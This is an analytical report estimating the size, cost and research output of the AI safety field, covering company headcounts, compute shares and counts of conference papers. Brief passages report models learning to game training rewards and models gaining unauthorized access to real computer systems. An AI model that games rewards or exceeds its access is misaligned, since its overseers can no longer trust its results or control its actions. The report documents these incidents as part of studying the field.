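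Hilton's three estimates are another way to gauge the gap. The estimate that included a share of academic research was 580 technical FTEs, two to three times as many as either of the others. If that ratio still held in 2025, McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would become roughly 1,300 to 1,800. Adding his 489 non-technical FTEs would bring the field to between 1,800 and 2,300. This calculation is rough because the estimate of 580 was itself very uncertain and McAleese's newer list already includes some of the academics.

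Including everyone outside the safety organizations would bring back the problem of defining who counts, because many researchers do relevant work for other reasons. A commenter on Hilton's estimate thought it was a mistake to separate out the people working "directly" on existential risk. He argued that many other researchers do technically indistinguishable work, and that excluding them may put off people who are starting to take the risk seriously.

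### Estimates since the 2025 count

In *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, which 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Qureshi (2026) estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. She thinks McAleese's figure of 1,100 may be too low because it includes only organizations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety.

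Her estimate covers more kinds of risk than Hilton's did. It includes people working on the risks that AI will be misused to build weapons or help small groups seize power, as well as the risk that AI systems will escape human control. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also says that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, but that not all of them focus on systems that might seek power. Neither article gives a list of organizations, a confidence interval or a calculation, so readers cannot check this estimate as they can McAleese's.

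Both articles also describe McAleese's figure more narrowly than he does. One presents the 1,100 as people working on existential risks from AI, and the other compares it with an earlier figure for catastrophic risks. But McAleese's technical list covers research on jailbreaks and robustness, and his non-technical list includes institutes with much broader interests. So probably fewer than 1,100 people at the organizations he listed work specifically on existential risk, even if the worldwide number is higher.

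Better figures may already exist. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organization had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) but had not published them. From his own knowledge of the field, he was fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Even the low end of that range roughly matches the 80,000 Hours career guide's figure of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control.

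McAleese's list of posts included no newer headcount as of June 2026, so his 2025 count is still the most recent of these estimates that readers can check organization by organization. It leaves out any group that started after September 2025.

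## Estimating safety staff and resources inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies are the largest gap in most estimates of the field. They don't publish how many people work on safety or what that work costs, and they are large enough for a small error to matter. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employ more than 11,000 people. An error of five percentage points in the share who work on safety would change the total by about 550 people, nearly as many as the 604 active technical FTEs in McAleese's entire count.

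Many employees also do both safety and other work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and says many of these goals will need people from many departments. Even a manager with full access to the company's records would have to estimate how much of each person's time to count as safety work.

### The Glass.ai count

Olson published the Glass.ai figures on 18 March 2026. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work at the four companies. It found 373, of whom 119 were at Anthropic.

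Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety. According to the reprint in Mint, it included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. A narrow count of work on catastrophic risk would exclude much of this.

The firm also used broad criteria for whom to count. It included some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which are schemes that pay people for reporting flaws. The column describes all 373 as working full time on safety, but someone who reports an occasional flaw probably doesn't.

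Other errors probably lower the count. Researchers are hard to identify from public sources if they have no LinkedIn profile or list only an employer and a generic title. Olson acknowledged that the analysis probably missed some relevant staff at each company.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic replied that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't respond.

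The companies know their own staff, but they also benefit from appearing to take safety seriously, and nobody can check their objection without a number. An estimator can use 373 as a starting point for a broad count, but not as a minimum, because it includes some people who may not be full-time safety staff.

### Asking the companies directly

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked these companies for the number that Glass.ai tried to infer. Its survey asks each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent staff in each, counting each person once under their primary team. It also asks companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research. The table combines the answers in the institute's summer 2025 report with those in its *AI Safety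 Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Four FTEs in two teams | Did not return the survey |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in the 2025 report) | Confidential | More than 10 FTEs |
| OpenAI | Several teams, no number | Two team leaders and a list of topics, no number |
| Anthropic | None published | Names of teams, no number |
| Meta | None published | Names of teams, no number |
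| Google DeepMind | None published | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question appears |

The table gives staff numbers for only the two smallest safety operations, and these cover different kinds of work. Z.ai's ten or more staff work on immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention and filters. At xAI, three of the four people combined longer-term research with improvements to the company's models, and the fourth worked on product safety. A narrow count of safety staff might therefore include some of xAI's four and none of Z.ai's.

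The lists of teams show what kinds of work exist but give little indication of how much. OpenAI's list has eight topics, including interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and the oversight and control of AI systems, and each could occupy three people or fifty. An estimator could look up who wrote each team's papers, but would miss engineers who don't publish.

The survey question counts each person only under their primary team, which avoids double counting but leaves out safety work by people whose primary team does something else. It also covers only technical staff, so policy teams need a separate count.

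### Staff who move between safety and other work

Anthropic gave a rare number for this kind of work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. The effort began in early April, partly because the company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

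Adding these 150 engineers to the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic a few weeks earlier would be a mistake. If all 150 moved full time for three months, they contributed about 38 FTEs over the year. A one-day count would have included up to 150 of them in May but none in March. Their LinkedIn titles may not have changed.

It is also unclear how much of their work was AI safety. A broad count of safety work would include protecting model weights, but much reliability and privacy work is the same at any large software company. Anthropic did not say how they divided their time among the three areas, so a careful estimator would report the 150 engineers separately.

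The same post describes safety work by people who probably aren't on a safety team. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning environments to train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. In April, it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, and the employees responsible for each one used the time to test and repair it. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including tasks on which models could earn rewards by cheating.

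Some safety costs don't appear in headcounts or team budgets. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, and then paid to repeat the training. Accountants would normally record both the original and repeated training as model development costs, although a safety concern caused the second expense.

### Inferring effort from publications

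Companies' public research offers another way to estimate how they divide their effort between safety and other work. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (dating back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (dating back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index (which begins in 2023).

Finke gave only the titles to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded each safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety items changed over time.

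The share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, because people in the field generally regard Anthropic as the company most committed to safety. He suggested that Anthropic may do as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more, which would lower the share. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the study is weak evidence for ranking them.

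Readers of the cross-posted version found more serious problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. The omission lowers Anthropic's measured safety share, and could explain some of the decline if the company moved more of its safety posts there over time. Finke agreed to add the site to a second version.

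Another reader argued that no amount of extra public data would fix the study, because the important question is how much of the work on frontier language models is about safety, and companies publish little of that work. They rarely share research that would help a competitor build a more capable model, but many are willing to publish safety research. Google DeepMind also does a lot of science unrelated to its main language models and can publish it freely, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke had expected successful capabilities research to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that it is rarely published at all.

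Counting papers can greatly overstate the share of a company's researchers who work on safety. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, and each completes one project a year. If it publishes half the safety projects and 5% of the capabilities projects, it releases 50 safety papers and 45 capabilities papers. Safety then accounts for 53% of the papers but only 10% of the researchers.

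Finke himself thought the biggest flaw was treating every item as equal. A short blog post counts as much as a paper that took ten people a year, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does. He suggested using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors. That would measure published effort better but would still miss unpublished capabilities work.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

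Computing power is another measure of safety effort, and in AI research it can cost more than salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years.

The team lasted less than a year, and about 25 people remained when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the company never delivered the promised share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, even though the team never came close to using 20%.

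Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which supports part of the sources' account. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

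The only specific figure for what the team received is much weaker evidence. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of other reporting, puts the allocation at 1% to 2% and says it was often on the company's oldest hardware.

The wording of the pledge would have made it hard to enforce anyway. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of the total in July 2024, 2% in July 2025 and less than 1% in July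 2026.

In a 2024 letter about OpenAI's safety practices, five US senators asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its 20% promise "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

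Altman then described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in NDTV's version of the same report. Unlike the 2023 promise, this one did not favor research on superintelligence, and a company could meet it partly by counting the filters and tests it already runs on its products.

### Shares of computing power disclosed in 2026

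In August 2026 OpenAI gave another 20% figure, this time for the extra computing power that its new safety monitoring required (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the figure is relative to the work that OpenAI monitors, monitoring uses 20 of every 120 units of computing power, or about 17% of the total. This is real safety spending, but it goes to supervising current models. It does not show how much OpenAI spends on research, or that the company has kept its 2023 pledge.

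Anthropic has come closer to disclosing a usable figure for safety's share of its resources. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that companies report how they allocate computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, by the company's own estimate, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

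Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. EconoTimes gives 12% as the share used by AI-driven research and development, a separate measurement, so Scripps News probably combined the two.

The 6% is a share of the computing power used for research and development only. Anthropic also uses a great deal of computing power to run its models for customers, so safety research must take a smaller share of the company's total. The figure covers a single week, which one large training run or a burst of safety tests could make unrepresentative. It also dates from before Anthropic expanded its monitoring in August in response to incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

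### Turning staff into an annual cost

Anthropic is the best company for a worked example because there are figures for its safety staff, its computing costs and the share of its research computing that goes to safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $17.9 billion. Josh You puts the figure for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

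The cost has two parts:

annual safety cost = (safety staff × cost per person) + (total computing cost × share used for research × share of research used for safety)

The low case uses the Glass.ai count unadjusted and assumes that only half of the computing power Anthropic attributes to safety would meet a narrow definition. The high case doubles the staff, because Anthropic says the count is too low, and includes the full 6%. The cost per person covers salary, stock, benefits and office costs. Those costs and the share of computing used for research are assumptions, not published figures.

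| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 119 | 238 |
| Cost per person (assumed) | $400,000 | $1.5 million |
| **Staff cost** | **$48 million** | **$357 million** |
| Total computing cost per year | $17.9 billion | $40 billion |
| Share used for research (assumed) | 25% | 60% |
| Share of research used for safety | 3% | 6% |
| **Computing cost of safety** | **$134 million** | **$1.44 billion** |
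| **Total** | **$182 million** | **$1.8 billion** |

The high total is about ten times the low one. Computing accounts for roughly three quarters of the cost in both cases, so an estimate based only on salaries would miss most of the spending. In the low case, doubling the staff would add $48 million, while doubling safety's share of research computing would add $134 million.

The calculation assumes that an hour of computing costs the same whoever uses it. If safety researchers get older chips, as the unsigned account alleges happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, the calculation overestimates the cost of their computing. The inputs also come from different months of a year in which Anthropic grew very quickly.

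Extending the result to all four companies is more speculative, because the other three have not disclosed a comparable share. If each spent as much per safety employee as Anthropic does in the example, the four would spend a total of about $0.6 billion a year in the low case, which uses the 373 staff that Glass.ai counted, and $5.6 billion in the high case, which assumes twice as many. Staff alone would cost between $0.15 billion and $1.1 billion. Any total for the whole field should list the companies separately, since the uncertainty about them could be larger than some of the other amounts included.

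In its 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI mentioned that its nonprofit foundation had promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protecting society from AI risks as one focus. This sum should not be counted as internal safety spending, because it is not the budget of OpenAI's own safety teams and part of it may go to other causes.

### What companies would have to disclose

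A company could settle most of these questions by publishing the following figures once a year:

- the definition of safety work it used, with separate results for a narrow and a wide version
- the number of FTEs on safety teams on a stated date, with technical staff, policy staff and temporary fellows listed separately
- an estimate of the safety work done by everyone else, including the length of any temporary reassignment
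- the full cost of those people, including shares
- the computing power used for safety research and for monitoring, as shares of both research computing and the company's total, over the whole year
- payments to outside researchers and testers, so that nobody counts the same money again in the recipients' budgets.

Companies already have much of this information because they pay their staff and decide who gets to use their chips. Kahn reported that OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter even in 2023. It would be harder to estimate how much time employees spend on safety when they also do other work, but surveying a random sample of them would give a rough figure.

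*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to produce the computing figures. Each company would record every job its chips run, including the type of work, the kind of chip and the hours used. It would adjust for the differences between chips, sort the jobs and publish the totals. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it separates capabilities work from everything else. That second category includes serving customers, so safety work would need its own category to be measured.

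Outside checks would matter because a company may want to give different impressions to different audiences. Anthropic told a newspaper columnist that an estimate of its safety staff was too low. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the blogger Zvi thought, as he wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company could also change its reported proportion of safety staff by relabeling borderline jobs, without changing the work.

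Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the error could be larger than the entire share that Anthropic uses for safety research. Auditors would therefore need to directly examine the jobs labeled as safety. They could try this when Anthropic gives independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, as it plans to do, to monitor measurements such as how it allocates computing power.

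## Counting safety research through published papers

Organization headcounts miss many people who publish papers, so several groups have measured safety research using the titles and abstracts that conferences and journals put online.

To count safety papers, researchers first choose a set of papers, such as everything that certain conferences accepted over several years, and write a definition of safety research. Reading tens of thousands of papers would take too long, so they use a computer model to compare each title and abstract with the definition. They check a sample of the model's labels against labels from people or a second model. Finally, they divide the number of safety papers by the total number of papers in the set.

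Older counts used simpler methods. In *AI Safety: State of the Field Through Quantitative Lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for safety-related terms and adjusted the searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. They found strong growth from 2015 to 2019, most of it in interpretability and explainable AI. Keyword searches can return irrelevant papers when a word has several meanings. "Alignment", for example, can mean lining up two images.

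The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* instead lists papers collected by hand, by asking safety organizations what they had produced and following the references in review articles. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change society profoundly.) This method allows a strict definition of safety research, but it is likely to miss researchers whom the safety organizations don't know.

### ETO's count of all AI research

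ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the widest count, estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over the period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

The articles come from a database of more than 280 million scholarly works, including journal articles, conference papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). ETO's *Documentation* explains how its staff found the ones about safety. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of these, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords, to label many more articles automatically, and trained a statistical model on those rough labels.

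On articles that people had labeled, the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so about 27% of the articles it flagged weren't about safety, and it missed about 20% of those that were. These errors partly cancel out. Multiplying 45,000 by the precision and dividing by the recall gives a corrected estimate of about 41,000 articles.

That correction may be too small. ETO took some of its test articles from conferences and workshops where safety is a common topic, and false alarms make up a larger share of flagged articles in a collection where safety is rare. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated AI articles, safety's true share would be about 1.3% instead of 2%.

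ETO's definition is broad. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* picked out prominent groups of papers that include work on gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from).

ETO has since updated its figures to cover 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles overall. Safety's share would then be nearly 3%.

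The increase from 2% may not be real. The edition covering 2018 to 2023 attributed about 13,500 articles, 30% of its 45,000, to American authors. The newer edition has fewer American articles, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and shows American output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024. ETO had changed how it identifies authors' institutions, and probably other parts of the database, so the editions are not directly comparable.

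### Two counts of conference papers

Two studies from 2026 cover far fewer papers but define safety more narrowly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* presents a public tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onward and assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

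Silva covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, including the same three, and filtered the papers in two stages. A cheap model first screened all 69,290 papers, classifying borderline ones as safety or ethics. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. A second model, given much longer instructions, then reread each of their abstracts and classified safety as the paper's main goal, one of several equal goals or a side note. Removing the papers where safety was a side note left 2,182.

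The table compares the two studies in selected years.

| Year | Safety papers in the tracker | Tracker's share | Safety papers in Silva's study | Silva's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 of 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 of 14,513 | 4.0% |
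| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% | Not covered | Not covered |

The two studies report similar shares in every year they both cover, and both shares more than double between 2023 and 2024. But the studies are not independent. About 59% of Silva's papers come from the tracker's three conferences. Both studies also used models from the DeepSeek family and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, so they probably share many of the same errors.

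The long-run growth rates also depend on very small starting numbers. The tracker shows safety's share growing about 25-fold since 2019, when the model identified nine safety papers. If it missed another nine that year, the true growth would be about half as large.

### Why 2%, 6.4% and 8.3% can all be right

The share depends most on the years counted. ETO's 2% covers 2018 to 2023, before most of the growth at the big conferences. The tracker's papers for 2019 to 2023 combined give a share of 0.9%, as do Silva's for 2020 to 2023. ETO's share is therefore about twice as high as the others over similar years.

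ETO's broader definition probably explains that gap, because the two conference studies put much of the work on robustness, explainability and bias in categories other than safety. ETO's choice of papers, however, may lower its figure. ETO measures safety as a share of all English-language AI research, which includes a great deal of applied work in areas such as medicine and robotics, and probably little of that work is about safety. ETO's definition might therefore give more than 2% at the leading machine-learning conferences.

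The difference between 6.4% and 8.3% is mostly a year's growth, since the tracker's own figure for 2025 is 6.1%. The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year. The three conferences have had similar shares in the past, so adding NeurIPS may not change the figure much.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* shows how much a count of safety papers depends on the definition of safety, even when the papers searched are the same. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject. They used the keywords in the remaining 6,442 papers to class 2,874 as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as a mixture.

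Silva found 4,317 of these papers in the ten-conference set and compared the labels. This is how Silva's first stage classified the papers that Roytburg and Miller had placed in each group, with explainability separated from the rest of their safety class:

| Roytburg and Miller's group | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
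| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies mostly agree on what counts as ethics research but not on what counts as safety research. Roytburg and Miller include research on making any AI system robust, such as getting an image classifier to work on blurry photographs. Silva counts only work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems.

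A wider definition can still give a smaller share, however. Roytburg and Miller's 2,874 safety papers are 2.8% of their full set, slightly below the 3.1% that Silva found across all years. Their method drops any paper that has none of the keywords. Their set also lacks NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, the year when safety papers were most common, and includes workshop papers and demonstrations that Silva left out.

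### Checking the labels

A language model classifying 70,000 papers can get many of them wrong, so its results need checking. Silva had a second model, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper. Agreement was weaker on how central safety or ethics was to a paper. The models gave the same answer 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46.

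Kappa is so much lower because it discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement can be high when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each labeled 90% of papers "central" at random, they would agree on 82% of them. Silva's figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%. The two models' 85% agreement is therefore about 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), which researchers usually call moderate.

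Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic less affected by this, was 0.79. One of the study's authors also reviewed the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about centrality, and sided with the study's main model on 29. This is reassuring, but an outside reviewer might have judged differently, and the review could not catch papers that both models got wrong.

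The uncertainty affects the level of the result more than the trend. If Silva had kept every possible safety paper from the first stage, the shares would have been about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher. The 2025 share would have been around 8% instead of 6.4%, but the rise since 2020 would still have been steep.

Roytburg and Miller's keyword search caught 91% of known safety papers in a test but had a false-positive rate of 41%, so they added a language model. Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but they also report agreement on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925. The figure therefore appears to be the raw agreement rate, and the true kappa is probably lower.

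The tracker's developers instead revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied with its classifications. They publish its reasoning for every paper it classified as safety research. Readers can use this to find papers that were wrongly included, but it is harder to spot safety papers that the model put in another class.

### What the safety papers study

Interpretability is the largest topic in both conference studies. In Silva's study, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend) together make up 72% of the safety papers.

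| Main topic | Silva, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Supervising systems whose work is hard to check | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |
| Scheming and deception by AI systems | 14 | 34 |
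| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| All other topics | 209 (10%) | 166 (7%) |

The four rows on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk contain the 28 papers already mentioned from Silva's study (1.3% of its total) and 101 papers from the tracker (4.3%). Some of the difference probably comes from the 2026 papers, which Silva didn't include. The lists of topics also differ, since Silva has separate categories for general tests of harm and for outside audits, with 104 papers between them. The tracker's model may have put similar papers under dangerous capabilities.

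Donors therefore can't rely on the exact number of papers about a topic such as control, but even the higher figures are small. The tracker's 55 papers on dangerous capabilities come from eight years of conferences, during which tests for these capabilities became central to companies' safety policies.

The topics of safety papers have changed as language models have spread. In 2020, 56% of the safety papers Silva counted were about understanding how models work, but by 2025 this had fallen to 33%. The share on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal AI agent would reason and act, fell from 18% to under 1%. Silva counted only 34 safety papers in 2020, six of them on agent foundations.

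About 94% of Silva's safety papers report automated measurements, while 0.8% draw evidence from AI systems in actual use. The papers therefore contain little direct evidence about whether a safety method works once people depend on it.

### Who writes the papers

The tracker's developers also searched the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgments in the full texts for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, then used a language model to check each match. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that they could retrieve, 150 (16%) had such a link, compared with five of nine in 2019.

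Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a visible link to safety organizations or their funders. Subtracting the 2026 papers leaves about 450 of 1,350, or a third, for 2019 to 2025. The number of linked papers has grown, but most of the recent growth in papers has come from researchers with no visible link.

The count of 150 is a minimum because the search covered only organizations on the list, and only where they appeared in the first-page affiliations or the beginning of the acknowledgments. The developers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the share only to about 17%, although organizations missing from the list could raise it further.

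This finding supports the objection that lists of safety organizations omit many researchers. It does not show that the field is six times as large as those lists suggest, because an author may write one safety paper and spend the rest of the year on something else. Some of the unlinked papers may also have little to do with severe risks. The tracker doesn't rate papers by their relevance to existential risk, partly because its developers found that language models are poor at this.

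How important a company looks depends on whether one counts only the papers it led or every paper with at least one of its authors. Google DeepMind led 42 of the tracker's safety papers but had at least one author on 107. OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The training program MATS led the most papers, with 48.

Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. These counts show who funded published research, but not how much money they gave.

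### What papers leave out

Company work is the largest known gap in these counts. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that not all of it becomes a public paper. Publication counts can therefore be misleading. In ETO's newer data, the ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

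Some nonprofits also keep results private. Juric and colleagues reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work.

The conference studies also miss blog posts, industry reports and preprints that never reach a main conference program. ETO includes preprints but leaves out research available only in Chinese. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because many later appear as conference papers and could be counted twice.

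Counts of published papers could miss much of the work in a young field that often shares ideas online. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a database built with a language model, was still being extended to include posts from the Alignment Forum and similar sites. Counts of published papers also leave out rejected ones. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, so a researcher can spend a year on safety without adding to the count.

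Paper counts include very little policy work. The tracker has 34 papers on policy, governance, strategy and forecasting, or 1.5% of its safety papers, and Silva's study has 27, or 1.2%. But in McAleese's headcount, non-technical workers make up nearly half the field. People who brief legislators or draft standards have little reason to submit their work to a machine-learning conference, so a falling share of policy papers would not mean that fewer people work on policy.

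## Combining the headcounts and measuring growth

Lists of organizations, searches for company staff and counts of papers each include people the others miss. Combining them gives a more complete total, as long as the estimator avoids counting anyone twice. Totals for two dates show how fast the field is growing, but only if both cover the same kinds of people.

### An illustrative combined headcount

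*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at 1,100 FTEs, and McAleese's tables place 105 of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mint reported that Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at the same three companies and xAI. Replacing the 105 with the 373 gives a total of 1,368, or about 1,370, which is an illustration and not a published estimate.

The next step is to add researchers outside the listed organizations. In the conference tracker, 804 of the safety papers from 2026 had no visible link to a known safety organization, program or funder. Nobody has measured how much work goes into such a paper, so the calculation uses an assumed range of 0.5 to 2 person-years per paper. Half a person-year could be two doctoral students working for three months each, and two person-years could be a team of four working for six months.

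| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's total, September 2025 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Remove his entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | −105 | −105 |
| Add Glass.ai's count for those companies and xAI, March 2026 | +373 | +373 |
| Add the researchers behind 804 papers from 2026 | +402 | +1,608 |
| **Total FTEs** | **1,770** | **2,976** |

The field would therefore have roughly 1,800 to 3,000 FTEs, or about 2,200 if each paper took one person-year.

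The total depends most on how much work each paper is assumed to take. Raising that assumption from 0.5 to 2 person-years adds about 1,200 FTEs. If Glass.ai had missed as many company staff as it found, the total would rise by 373, and a 10% error in McAleese's figure would change it by 110. To narrow the range, an estimator could take a random sample of the 804 papers and ask their authors how much time they spent on them.

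The paper count is also uncertain because it leaves out NeurIPS 2026 and rejected papers, which makes the total too low. But summing McAleese's rows gives about 130 FTEs in university groups, and some of those groups may have written some of the 804 papers. If so, the calculation counts their members twice.

The inputs also have different dates and definitions. McAleese's list is six months older than the Glass.ai search, and much of the work behind the 2026 papers probably took place in 2025. Neither Glass.ai nor the tracker's developers limited their counts to catastrophic risks, so a donor who cares only about those should expect a much smaller number.

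### Estimating the people missing from both lists

Adding lists together cannot reveal people who appear on none of them. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by catching and marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the size of a field from two lists of names:

estimated total = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both lists

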